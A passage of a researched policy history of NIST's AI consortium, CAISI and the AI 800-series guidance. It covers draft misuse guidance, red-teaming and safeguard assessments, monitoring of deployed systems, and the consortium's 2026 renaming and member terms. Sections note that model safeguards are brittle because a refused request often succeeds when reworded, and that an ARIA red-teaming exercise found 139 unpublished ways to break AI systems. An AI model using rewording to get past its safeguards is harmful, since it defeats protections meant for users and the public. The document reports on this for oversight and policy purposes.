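The taskforce's subjects include nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members were to contribute specialists and technical facilities and to work together on new evaluations and benchmarks, risk assessments and red-teaming. Much of this resembles the consortium's work on capability evaluations and red-teaming. But a national laboratory that works on nuclear weapons can judge whether a model's advice about them is correct, which a software company or university usually cannot do and in many cases cannot legally attempt.

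The taskforce grew under CAISI, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. The developer agreements let evaluators from across government take part in CAISI's tests, and these evaluators regularly gave feedback through the taskforce. A company that signed with CAISI could therefore have weapons scientists and intelligence specialists examine its model without signing a separate agreement with each agency.

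### Who is left out

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American developer of frontier models now took part in pre-release testing. That is true only if one leaves out Meta, a founding member of the consortium that was not among the five companies. Meta may still have had an agreement, since the xAI case shows that CAISI's predecessor did not announce all of its agreements. But xAI got its agreement without joining the consortium, so membership was neither necessary nor sufficient for access to CAISI's testing.

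Most members could not have signed an agreement of this kind because they have no frontier model to submit. NIST's founding list (2024) includes Bank of America, the Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. Organisations like these use AI systems, represent people who do, or study how the systems fail. They can report when a system that passed its tests fails in a bank or a clinic, which the developer's own engineers may learn of late. The national security agencies in TRAINS have no particular reason to look for such failures.

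Independent testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research were in a better position. Lutnick had included "evaluators" among the private bodies CAISI could make agreements with, and Edwards reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. CAISI had also partnered with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to develop approaches to evaluation. CAISI was evidently willing to work with outsiders other than the large developers, but it chose them one at a time, and organisations it did not choose had no equivalent of the consortium's standing invitation to contribute.

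A working consortium could have helped with a weakness in the separate agreements. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes CAISI's findings can withdraw. Outsiders also cannot check CAISI's results by repeating a test on an unreleased model. But if CAISI published its method, they could examine it and try it on publicly available models. Rival companies, academics and civil society groups would each have their own reasons to look for flaws in it. The Action Plan gave the consortium a similar job in July 2025, but in May 2026 NIST was still recruiting people to do it.

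## What became of the working groups' unfinished documents

By May 2026, when NIST called for new members, it had apparently published nothing in the consortium's name from the work members presented at the December 2024 plenary. AISI's guidance on misuse, which covers some of the same ground, had not gone beyond a second draft. NIST credited the consortium in a March 2026 report on monitoring AI systems after release, but that topic was not on the list of work presented in December 2024.

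NIST took advice from several groups on most of these subjects, so a later document can resemble the consortium's work without deriving from it. The most reliable evidence of a connection is an acknowledgement by NIST.

### The voluntary reporting template

The reporting template belonged to the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which NIST completed in July 2024. The profile describes twelve risks of generative AI, including false statements presented as fact, leaks of personal data and harmful bias, and suggests ways to manage them. It concentrates on how organisations govern their use of AI, track the origin of content, test systems before release and disclose incidents. Organisations choose the actions that suit them, so two companies can follow the profile while doing quite different things, and a customer can't easily compare them.

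A common form would have made comparison easier. The template's questions are not public, but they presumably followed the profile. A bank with a customer service chatbot, for instance, might have reported who could take the chatbot offline, how often it gave wrong answers about fees in tests before launch, whether customers knew they were reading AI-generated text, and how the bank handled errors found later. It is unclear whether the bank would have sent the form to NIST, shared it with other members or published it. This matters because organisations usually admit less in public than in confidence.

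Members had "key findings" on the template by December 2024, so they had probably drafted or tried out some version of it. There is no public trace of the template or the findings after that.

The profile may have become an obstacle. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. The profile treats harmful bias, information integrity and environmental impact as risks, so a form based closely on it would have asked about subjects the White House wanted NIST to drop. But NIST did not abandon the profile, which it cited in a later report, AI 700-2. The renamed consortium has a task group that will write templates for documenting AI systems, but NIST did not mention the earlier template when it announced the group.

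The profile is also not clearly the consortium's own work. In the acknowledgements, NIST thanks its staff, guest researchers and the Generative AI Public Working Group, which it set up before the consortium.

### The guidance on misuse

NIST AI 800-1, AISI's guidance for developers on misuse, was much closer to completion in January 2025. It covers the risk that someone will deliberately use a general-purpose model to cause serious harm, such as by developing a weapon, attacking computer systems or generating sexual images of real people without their consent. AISI counted only the marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what a person could already do with other tools.

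In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute set out seven objectives, which start before the developer trains a model. The developer first looks at similar models already in use to predict what the new model will be able to do. It then writes threat profiles, each identifying who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model would help with, and the harm that could follow. A criminal group and a foreign government might both use a model to find flaws in software, but they would use those flaws differently, so each gets its own profile. The developer estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat and plans its safeguards accordingly.

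The next two objectives concern theft and testing. If a model's safety depends on keeping it confidential, AISI advised the developer to build it only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft, and to adjust or halt development if that risk rose. AISI suggested starting with cheap automated tests, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and moving to more expensive and precise measurements if the results are unclear or worrying. It also advised evaluators to try to get the best possible performance out of the model, because an attacker would try to do the same.

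Under the guidance, a developer that can't manage the remaining risk should consider changing or delaying the release. AISI suggested leaving a margin of safety because people find new ways to misuse a model after its release. Once the model is in use, the developer should monitor for misuse, respond to incidents, and publish regular reports on its tests and safeguards. It should also promise not to sue researchers who look for flaws in good faith. For each practice, AISI listed records a developer could keep. The guidance resembles the reporting template in this way, but it covers only misuse and is mainly for the companies that build the models.

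The guidance is voluntary, and it leaves the most important judgement, how much risk to tolerate, to the developer. A company could follow every recommendation and still release a model that others thought too dangerous. If the company shared its records, outsiders could at least see how it had reached the decision.

NIST wrote that in the second draft AISI had adapted the guidance for developers of open models, explained marginal risk more clearly and added material for other companies in the supply chain. In comments that March, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer statement of the guidance's limits and pointed out that the guidance would not help developers prevent improper bias or unlawful discrimination. The same month, WIRED reported that NIST had removed AI fairness from the skills it wanted from consortium members.

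Comments on AI 800-1 closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in an online policy tracker, gives the status as "in consultation" and lists no step after comment processing, which began that day. There is no known final version or notice of withdrawal, so the document is best classed as a draft.

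The loss of Biden's executive order does not fully explain the delay. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cited the order as one basis for the guidance, but it also cited an October 2024 national security memorandum and the National AI Initiative Act, a statute that stayed in force. The glossary defines the covered models without relying on the order. NIST would have had to rewrite the introduction and several references, but it could have kept most of the recommendations, which also fit the tasks Lutnick gave CAISI. CAISI may have preferred to publish narrower technical guidance, and its 2026 publications are consistent with that, but NIST has not explained the delay.

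### Chemical and biological misuse

At the plenary, members presented takeaways on three parts of this problem: threat modelling, capability assessment and evaluation methodology. NIST published only these headings. The draft misuse guidance uses similar concepts, so it gives some idea of what the work involved.

A threat model for a toxic agent would cover each step an attacker must complete: choosing the agent, obtaining the materials, making it and delivering it. An AI model might help a lot with the first step and very little with the others, and existing controls on materials might stop the attack anyway. Capability assessment measures how well a model performs the steps that matter, and evaluation methodology examines how far those measurements can be relied on. A model that does well on written questions about laboratory work may be of little use to a novice at the bench, and the U.S.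 AI Safety Institute warned that dangerous abilities suggested by inexpensive tests may not show up in more rigorous ones.

Realistic tests are difficult because nobody can responsibly check a model's advice by making a weapon. Some of the relevant knowledge is also closely guarded, so a developer may not have access to people who could judge the answers. This was a good reason to put developers, biologists and government scientists in one group.

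Less than six weeks after the plenary, AISI published its second draft of AI 800-1 with a sixteen-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse. Given the subject and timing, the consortium could plausibly have contributed, but NIST credited outside commenters and did not connect the appendix with the consortium's group.

In October 2024, AISI issued a separate request for information about AI models built for chemistry and biology, whereas the consortium's group was studying general-purpose models. NIST does not appear to have published a report on the responses.

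Of the working groups behind the plenary items, NIST has expressly revived only the chemical and biological one. In May 2026 it announced that it was restarting the group in the renamed consortium so that members could share insights on new approaches to measurement and evaluation. It did not say what had happened to the takeaways from 2024, which cannot be traced.

The silence may have a harmless explanation. A detailed threat model for a biological weapon is also a partial plan for one, and AISI's draft advised developers that it might be right to share the most sensitive details only with national security authorities. NIST may have applied the same rule to the consortium. That would justify withholding the details, but NIST could still have published a general account of the methods.

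### Safeguards and red-teaming

The safeguards assessments focused on models offered as a service, so members had begun with the case in which a developer has the most control. The company running such a model can screen requests, block answers, suspend users and withdraw the model, but it loses most of these options when it lets the public download the model.

Even there, the safeguards were "often underdeveloped and brittle", according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI), because a model trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply if someone rewords it. Few techniques existed for judging whether a safeguard would work in real use. AISI's draft contains a long table of possible measures, from filtering the training data to releasing a model in stages, and advises developers to get evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it.

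The consortium's assessments would have been useful at this point, but they were still at an early stage in December 2024 and also cannot be traced. None of the six task groups announced in May 2026 is specifically for safeguards. The government continued to work on AI security through CAISI, which has worked directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, but NIST has not said that CAISI used the consortium's assessments.

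The red-teaming working group's output is even harder to trace because NIST listed no product from the group among the plenary's highlights. Biden's order had told NIST to write guidelines on red-teaming. NIST's page about that assignment presents the first draft of AI 800-1 as part of its response and says the Generative AI Public Working Group supported the work. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) reports that NIST released Dioptra, free software for testing how AI systems withstand attacks, on the same day as that draft. Neither source credits the consortium.

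The red-teaming section of AISI's second draft recommends testers who are independent of the developer, have no incentives that conflict with finding flaws, and know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. If they have less time or skill than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving them more access or dividing a hard task into smaller ones. The draft also suggests that developers consider waiving their terms of service and legal liability for testers, since a tester who fears a lawsuit will be less thorough. Members of the red-teaming group may have helped with this advice, but there is no public evidence that they did.

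A better-known red-teaming report from the same period has no documented connection to the consortium. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of ARIA, NIST's programme for evaluating AI systems in use. Humane Intelligence helped run the exercise. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the researchers found 139 new ways to break the systems, but the results never became public, "reportedly for political reasons".

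One participant confirmed the report's existence in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website. The participant wrote that the report documented the vulnerabilities and the methods of exploiting them, and that it "was never published". The participant only hints at the reason, noting that this was in January 2025 and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions. The post is good evidence that the report remained unpublished, but not of why.

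Publishing a report on ways to break AI systems can be risky before developers have had time to fix the flaws. That risk might explain a delay of some months or the removal of working exploits, but it is a weaker explanation for withholding even a summary for most of a year.

Humane Intelligence belonged to the consortium, and some of the researchers may have worked for other members. But NIST ran the exercise under ARIA, and many consortium members also worked with NIST in other ways. The report's fate suggests that NIST's red-teaming work in general ran into difficulty in early 2025, but it is not evidence that anyone suppressed a document by the consortium's working group.

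### Synthetic content

NIST had already finished its main report on synthetic content by the time of the plenary. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4), published in final form in November 2024, surveys technical methods for showing where content came from and for detecting content made by AI. One method attaches a record of the content's origin to the file. Another adds a watermark, a pattern that software can detect but people normally do not notice. A website may strip out the record when a user uploads the file, and editing may damage the watermark. It is unclear how much the consortium's synthetic content group contributed to the report.

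Biden's order had called for a report on existing methods and then for guidance based on it. A June 2024 slide of the order's deadlines listed guidance on authenticating synthetic content with the date 26 January 2025 (NIST, 2024). Trump revoked the order six days before that date, and no guidance separate from the report is known.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to which AISI belonged, also drew up a joint research agenda on synthetic content. According to NIST, its priorities included the security and robustness of existing methods, the search for new ones, and safeguards to stop models from producing harmful content. These questions remained open after AI 100-4 was finished, and the consortium's group would have been a natural place to pursue them. But NIST reportedly removed the labelling of synthetic content from the members' agreement in March 2025, and none of the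 task groups of May 2026 has the subject in its name or description, so any follow-up by the consortium cannot be traced.

### CAISI's later guidance

CAISI continued the AI 800 series in 2026, although the first document in the series had no final version. On 30 January it published a draft of AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations, where software gives a language model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. The draft advises evaluators on choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI accepted comments until 31 March, and there is no known final version.

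AI 800-2 shares some advice with AI 800-1, AISI's earlier misuse guidance, which recommended automated tests as a first check for dangerous abilities and asked developers to describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* attributes the practices in AI 800-2 to CAISI's experience of testing frontier models with leading American AI organisations, and to research "at NIST and beyond". The last phrase could cover almost anyone's research, and it does not acknowledge the consortium. Evaluators with experience of benchmarks could easily have arrived at the same advice independently.

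AI 800-3 covers the use of statistical models in benchmark evaluations. According to NIST's *New Report* on the publication, CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory produced it to make the results of such evaluations more statistically valid. This aim is close to the measurement science NIST had wanted from the consortium since 2023, but the similarity does not show that consortium members took part.

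The evidence is much better for AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. The first two workshops were by invitation, one with 33 people from federal agencies and the other with 26 outside experts. The third, in May, was for the consortium and had 157 attendees. The report calls the organizations CAISI and the NIST AI Consortium, although they were still AISI and AISIC when the workshops took place.

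The consortium workshop was held about two months after members received their revised agreement and shortly before Lutnick announced CAISI, so joint work had not stopped in March. FedScoop later complained that NIST had released no records of the consortium's meetings, but it overlooked this one, which AI 800-4 describes in an appendix. The workshop was easy to miss because NIST's *New Report* on AI 800-4 mentions "three practitioner workshops" without saying that one was for the consortium.

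The appendix also gives an unusually clear account of what members did. CAISI staff had sorted an initial set of 23 papers into draft categories of monitoring, with some help from three AI models. At the workshop, members first devised their own categories so that the staff's draft would not influence them. They then saw the draft and said what was missing or redundant. In a second session, they listed what their organisations wanted to measure and what prevented them from doing so. Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme, and Rao and colleagues revised the categories in response.

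The final version has six categories, which cover whether a system still works as intended, whether its service is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has. NIST acknowledges that consortium members contributed and explains how, but their exact influence is hard to measure because the report attributes its quotations to workshop attendees in general. The attendance figures are also inconsistent, with 216 people across the three workshops but a total of more than 250 in the appendix.

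AI 800-4 is also the only later document in the series known to draw on AI 800-1. At the consortium workshop, attendees described their roles by choosing from a list that included compute providers, companies that deploy models, outside evaluators and academic researchers. AI 800-4 states that these roles were based on the third section of AI 800-1, which covers participants in the AI supply chain. AISI had expanded its guidance for those participants in the second draft. Staff were therefore still using part of the draft two months after comments on it closed. They used it only to classify attendees, and AI 800-4 does not present its findings on monitoring as a continuation of the earlier guidance.

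The two documents overlap on monitoring. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on monitoring methods, and NIST listed the lack of trusted guidelines among the main gaps. AI 800-1 already contained some guidance on monitoring for misuse. In it, AISI had suggested scanning a model's traffic with inexpensive software first and sending suspicious cases to human reviewers, which saves money and exposes fewer users' conversations. AISI also recommended rehearsing responses to urgent incidents and sharing verified reports of misuse with other developers. This advice would not have answered most of the practitioners' questions, which went well beyond misuse, but a final version of AI 800-1 would have given them a starting point.

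In the dispute over the 2025 agreement, a former AISI collaborator complained to WIRED that "human flourishing" was too vague an aim to use. AI 800-4 keeps the aim, and its category for wider effects covers whether a system promotes human flourishing. But the report lists defining metrics for beneficial effects on people as an unsolved problem.

Staff changes will make it harder to reconstruct what happened to the earlier documents. AI 800-4 has eight authors, and four of them had left NIST by the time it came out in March 2026, less than a year after the workshops. If turnover was similar among staff who worked with the 2024 groups, some of the people who knew the status of each unfinished document may also have left.

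### Items and outcomes

"Untraceable" in this table means no later public version or result is known. NIST may hold drafts, and members may have used the work privately.

| Item | State by January 2025 | Latest known state | Outcome | Public credit to the consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Final, July 2024 | Cited by NIST in AI 700-2 | Finished | None known; NIST thanks a separate public working group |
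| Voluntary reporting template | Members had presented findings | No public template | Untraceable | Yes, for the findings presented in 2024 |
| Misuse guidance (AI 800-1) | Second public draft | Comments closed in March 2025; list of roles reused in AI 800-4 | Still a draft | None known; NIST credits outside commenters |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Members had presented takeaways | Group restarted in May 2026 | Work continued in the renamed consortium; 2024 results untraceable | Yes, for the 2024 takeaways |
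| Safeguards assessments | Members had described challenges and next steps | No public assessment | Untraceable | Yes, for the 2024 presentation |
| Red-teaming group's work | No separate product announced | No public product | Untraceable | None for a specific document |
| ARIA red-teaming report | Written after the October 2024 exercise | Unpublished, according to a participant | Withheld; no known link to the consortium | None known |
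| Synthetic content report (AI 100-4) | Final, November 2024 | No known follow-up by the consortium | Finished; follow-up untraceable | Unclear |
| Monitoring report (AI 800-4) | Not yet begun | Final, March 2026 | Finished; new work from 2025 | Yes, for the May 2025 workshop |

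## A new name and new terms for members, May to July 2026

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed AISIC the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium (NIST AI Consortium) and invited new members for the first time since January 2024. It made the change in a Federal Register notice and issued a press release the same day. At the end of July it published a page of answers to members' questions, and most of what is publicly known about the new terms comes from that page.

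### The notice of 29 May

Most of the consortium's stated purpose in the new notice, 91 FR 32007, still comes from NIST's 2023 founding notice, 88 FR 75276. Like the AI Action Plan, the new notice leaves out "safe and trustworthy" and the special attention to the most advanced systems. NIST restored the word "use", which the plan had dropped, but not "responsible". This has some practical value because a consortium concerned with use can study systems after customers have bought them, as members did at the monitoring workshop in May 2025.

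NIST shortened another sentence in the same way. Its reasons for expanding its AI measurement work in 2023 were to manage the broad risks of AI, help protect the public and the planet, reduce uncertainty in the market, and encourage "even more extraordinary AI technological innovations". In the 2026 press release, NIST quoted Craig Burkhardt, by then its deputy director, giving only the last of these reasons, in almost the same words.

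NIST cited the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Trump's Executive Order 14179 and the Action Plan as grounds for the change. The 2023 notice had already relied partly on a section of the US Code that the Act had added. The order and the plan replaced Biden's order, and a later president could withdraw both, as Trump had withdrawn Biden's. In the press release, NIST also presented the change as a step in its Strategy for American Technology Leadership in the 21st Century, which aims to speed new technologies from development to adoption in partnership with US industry.

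The revised scope centres on measurement, innovation and adoption. NIST wanted the group to build an "AI evaluation ecosystem", invest in science that uses AI, and promote the use of American AI systems. It divided the work among six task groups, and the notice also has a longer list of focus areas. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), apparently a machine-written summary, lists thirteen focus areas, including health care, forensic science, energy, agriculture, privacy engineering and high-security data centres.

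Another of the thirteen is authenticating digital content. WIRED reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed this subject from the members' agreement, so if the summary is accurate, it was back fourteen months later. NIST confirms on its application page that the notice gives examples of focus areas, some chosen for "current domestic priorities", but does not list them there.

### Whether NIST dropped safety

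NIST described these changes as an expansion. It wrote that the new name reflected the group's "augmented goals", and in its July answers it listed AI metrology, standards development, technological innovation, investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption". Its description of how much of the old work would continue changed from "some" in May to "much" in July.

Reporters paid more attention to what had been removed. FedScoop saw a continuing trend away from safety. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, opened its report with the removal of "safety" from the consortium's name. It mentioned alongside it the 2024 Republican platform, which promised to repeal Biden's order and support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". WIRED had reported that the phrase "human flourishing" appeared in the 2025 members' agreement.

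The new name by itself is weak evidence for the press's interpretation, because AISI had lost its own name a year earlier and a consortium named after it needed a new one anyway. The change in purpose is better evidence. Cutting "safe and trustworthy" broadened the purpose, so a project on crop yields or factory automation now fits without any argument about risk. But it also removed the stated aim of the measurements. A member that wants to study discrimination in lending software now has to present it as a question of how well the software works or whether banks will adopt it.

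The consortium can therefore take on more subjects, as NIST said, and safety is no longer a reason for its existence, as the reporters said. Members didn't necessarily stop working on dangerous capabilities, since NIST announced in the same press release that it was restarting the chemical and biological group, and it kept security among the consortium's goals.

Promoting American systems may be harder to reconcile with the consortium's measurement work. A good test will sometimes show that an American product is worse than a foreign one, and a consortium that exists partly to promote American products has a reason not to publicize that result. NIST has long used measurement to help US industry, so the conflict is old, but it did not ask members in the 2023 notice to favour any country's products.

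### What existing members had to sign

Members did not have to reapply, but NIST was less clear about whether they had to accept new terms. It wrote in the notice that they "may be asked" to sign amendments to their agreements, but in the press release that they "must" sign one. The notice's wording allows for exceptions, such as an organisation that joined under something other than a CRADA.

The press release was probably more accurate. By the end of July, NIST's Technology Partnerships Office, which handles its agreements with outside organisations, had sent draft amendments to all original members "with active CRADAs". This wording suggests some of the original agreements were no longer active, though NIST did not say how many or why.

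This was the second time in about a year and a half that NIST had asked all members to agree to new terms. As in 2025, it announced no deadline for signing and did not explain what would happen to members that declined.

The July answers show what an ordinary member had to do. Suppose a university laboratory joined in February 2024, and its lead researcher (the "principal investigator" in the agreement) left for a company the following year. NIST's draft arrives in the summer of 2026 with her name on it, perhaps in an inbox that nobody reads any more. If the laboratory can't find the draft, NIST advises checking every relevant inbox and then writing to its agreements office, copying the consortium's address.

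The laboratory must not sign the draft, because NIST tells members not to execute an amendment that names an outdated investigator. Instead, the laboratory writes to the same two addresses, names the new investigator and gives NIST a contact. NIST verifies the new investigator and sends the contact a revised draft. Someone with the legal authority to bind the university then signs it. In a university this is more likely to be an official in the research office than the investigator, though in a small company it might be the investigator. The amendment is complete when NIST returns a copy that both sides have signed.

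The corrected amendment would not cover two engineers whom the laboratory had hired since 2024. NIST planned to add new team members through a separate amendment after the current round, and they could not take part until both sides had signed it. This rule applies even to people who help with the research but never deal with NIST or the other members. The new investigator could therefore attend a meeting in August, when NIST expected activities to resume, while the engineers who run her tests were still waiting for the second amendment.

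A member that had changed its name also had to explain the change, send any relevant documents, and tell NIST whether it had kept its federal identification number or acquired a new one through a merger. After two and a half years, many of the original members must have needed a correction of this kind.

### Terms for newcomers

Any organisation that is a legal entity and can contribute expertise, products, data or models may apply. Individuals may not join in their own right. The letter of interest covers the same topics as in 2023. By October 2026 the online form also had fields for a lead researcher and a project team, although an applicant without a team could enter "unknown". NIST estimated that the form would take about five minutes.

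There is no deadline for letters. NIST planned to review them at regular intervals, probably twice a year, and to begin the first review by 28 July, 60 days after the notice. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) and the application page both give June as the starting month. On 30 July, NIST still wrote that the first review "will begin", but it may have copied the sentence from the notice, so this is weak evidence of a delay.

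NIST kept choosing among complete letters on a first come, first served basis. In July it added that it would screen and verify every applicant under its "internal processes and procedures" before offering an agreement, but it has not published the criteria. It has not announced a limit on membership either, so applying early may only mean joining sooner, and admission may depend more on the screening. The founding notice does not mention screening, but NIST could decline applicants then too, so it presumably did some checks.

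Organisations outside the United States go through the same screening, and NIST "encouraged" them to apply. The Australian design software company Canva and the Canadian AI developer Cohere had joined the consortium at the start. According to PolicyRisk, NIST can set up separate groups for national security research, choose their participants at its sole discretion, and impose additional security requirements on them. NIST was to settle the requirements for classified work later. If PolicyRisk is right, a foreign company, like most American members, could belong to the consortium without taking part in its most sensitive work.

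It is unclear whether members still pay a fee. In 2024 VentureBeat reported one of $1,000 a year. PolicyRisk's summary says there is "no cost to join", but that may be only because the notice does not mention a fee. The 2023 notice did not mention one either, and members still paid. NIST did not mention money in the press release, the July answers or the application page, so applicants may not find out until they see the CRADA.

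### What members may say in public

The amended CRADA gives members a single approved statement about the consortium. In it, the member says it is working with NIST to establish a measurement science that will identify tested and widely usable ways of measuring AI and promote its "innovative and secure" development and use. The rest is a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate commercial products through the consortium or endorse any product or service, and a reference to the two Federal Register notices.

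NIST set out this rule when asked whether a member could use the words "Member NIST AI Consortium" on LinkedIn or say it was excited to join. NIST replied that members should make no further public statements and that it would take "appropriate action", which it did not define, against any that did. Members may repost announcements about NIST's AI work only if NIST itself issued them.

Opinion articles have a separate procedure. A member sends the draft to the consortium's staff, who arrange for NIST's public affairs office to review and clear it. NIST did not specify whether this applies to anything a member publishes about AI or only to articles that mention the consortium. The second is much more likely, because many members are universities and advocacy groups that regularly write about AI policy, and it would be very unusual for them to submit all of that to a federal agency.

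Some of this probably predates 2026. When the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, joined the consortium under the old name, it announced in *FPF Joins the NIST Artificial Intelligence Safety Consortium* that it "is collaborating with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)". The approved statement of 2026 opens with the same words. The rest of the think tank's sentence closely follows the description of the consortium on NIST's website in 2024. Members therefore seem to have had a standard text from the beginning, whether in the CRADA or in separate guidance.

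Members said more than that in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum also said that it was "honored" to be included, and NIST published a page of members' statements at the launch, in which Adobe wrote about building AI "safely, ethically and responsibly". The 2023 agreement may have contained a similar limit that NIST did not enforce, so the restriction may not be new. But NIST's attitude did change, since in 2024 it collected the kind of remarks that it warned members against in 2026.

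NIST has a good reason to control some of these statements, because a company could easily advertise its membership as government approval of its products. The disclaimer prevents that. But this reason does not justify stopping a member from describing its own research. The restriction also makes the consortium harder to follow from outside, because a member now needs NIST's permission to report a result or make a complaint. Members' silence after July 2026 is therefore even weaker evidence that nothing was happening, or that they were content with the new terms.

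### Counting the members

NIST reported more than 290 members in December 2024 and "more than 280" in May 2026. These figures do not show that anyone left, because a consortium with 290 members also has "more than 280". NIST had been using the lower figure since June 2024, before it announced the higher one, and the lower figure was still on its consortium page in March 2026. In the May notice, NIST wrote that AISIC "brought together more than 280 organizations", which describes the old consortium and need not be a new count. NIST probably copied the number from its website.

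The current member list is better evidence of a change. NIST updated it on 20 October 2026, and it has about 190 entries, with a few organisations listed more than once. The inaugural list, which NIST published in February 2024, had roughly 225 entries, and about 90 of those have no obvious counterpart on the current list. The missing names include Accenture, AMD, Bank of America, Databricks, Hugging Face, Pfizer, Visa, Princeton, Stanford, the State of California, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and EleutherAI, whose director had spoken openly to WIRED about the 2025 revision.

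The list does not fit well with the idea that critics of the administration walked out or that NIST removed them. Some civil rights groups, such as UnidosUS, are missing, but the National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI remain, and Black in AI, which was not an inaugural member, has joined. Most of the missing companies have no known quarrel with the new terms. All the large AI developers from the first list remain, and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has joined them.

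Mergers explain a few of the missing names. Cisco bought the AI security company Robust Intelligence, Deloitte took over the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and both buyers are on the list. Other organisations may have let their CRADAs lapse, declined the amendment or still been waiting for a corrected draft in October. NIST does not explain the absences. One guess is that it rebuilt the list from the members that had completed their amendments, which would account for both the number and the variety of the missing names. If so, some could return as NIST finishes the paperwork.

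There is no known public statement from a member that withdrew or refused to sign. Any departures could have happened at any time after December 2024. The shorter list is therefore evidence that the listed membership shrank, but not that the new terms drove members away.

### The consortium's place within NIST

At the launch in February 2024, NIST announced that the consortium would be "housed under" AISI. The consortium's own page described it as "housed under NIST" and its purpose as supporting the institute. The difference hardly mattered then, because AISI was part of NIST. It mattered more after AISI became CAISI, because the consortium could have either followed the institute or stayed with NIST.

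The 2026 documents suggest that the consortium stayed with NIST. NIST did not mention CAISI in the press release or the July answers, and the official it quoted, Burkhardt, was speaking for NIST as a whole. MeriTalk treated the consortium and CAISI as separate bodies, and described CAISI as the one responsible for evaluating frontier models. One of the questions NIST chose to answer in July was how the consortium's work relates to NIST's other AI research. It replied by restating the consortium's purpose and did not mention any other programme.

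The July answers identify some of the people who handle members' affairs. The Technology Partnerships Office deals with the contracts, a consortium manager adds and removes participants, and "membership engagement staff" pass draft articles to the public affairs office. These are administrative jobs, and NIST has not named the research unit that directs the work. NIST appears to run the consortium directly and to have published no formal tie between the consortium and CAISI.

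CAISI and the consortium could still work together without such a tie. CAISI's staff drew on a consortium workshop for the monitoring report that NIST published in March 2026, two months before the renaming. The members' contracts don't prevent this, because members sign with NIST rather than with one of its units.

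## The six task groups and what they inherit

NIST's May 2026 press release described each of the six task groups in only a sentence or two. In July, NIST repeated the descriptions almost word for word and wrote that it was "currently preparing for research" in these areas. Four of the groups are easier to understand because they attach to existing programmes, none of which began in the 2024 consortium. The programmes are NIST's Zero Drafts project, which covers both testing and documentation; ARIA, NIST's programme for evaluating AI systems in use; and BENGAL, which belongs to the US intelligence agencies.

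In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) divided its AI work between CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory. Mark Przybocki introduced the laboratory's part and also explained ARIA to the press in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Therefore, at least the annotation group probably works more closely with the laboratory than with CAISI.

### Zero drafts and the TEVV group

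A zero draft is a text that NIST writes before a standards body has started work on the subject. NIST began the project in March 2025 because people kept telling it two things that are hard to reconcile: AI standards were needed quickly, and they had to draw on many people who do not usually help to write standards. Standards committees work by consensus, which can take a long time. NIST hoped to shorten this by collecting views first and giving the committee a nearly complete text. NIST set out the following process:

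1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which to take up first and what each should cover.
2. For each topic it selects, NIST publishes an outline and invites comments.
3. NIST writes and publishes a first full draft.
4. NIST revises the draft in response to further comments.
5. NIST submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new standard.

NIST then loses control of the text. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is the first draft to reach step 3. According to the draft, NIST will submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, an international subcommittee on AI standards. INCITS/AI must decide to propose it, and SC 42 must accept it. Other countries' experts can then change it, and NIST will be "just one voice among many". Companies may ignore any resulting standard. A company that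 claims to conform must meet the requirements marked "shall", but the word does not create a legal duty.

The standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is at an earlier stage. On 30 July 2026, nearly seventeen months after the project began, NIST's website still had only an outline. NIST intends the standard to give organisations a general framework for planning tests around their own requirements, and has said the standard will not focus on specific methods.

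Suppose a railway buys software that predicts when train brakes need servicing. Verification would check whether the software meets its design requirements, such as flagging worn brakes at least a week ahead. Validation would check whether the warnings are useful to the depots, which may not have the staff to act on them. A standard of this kind could help the railway keep the two questions separate and write down what would count as success, but it probably wouldn't specify how many brakes to inspect.

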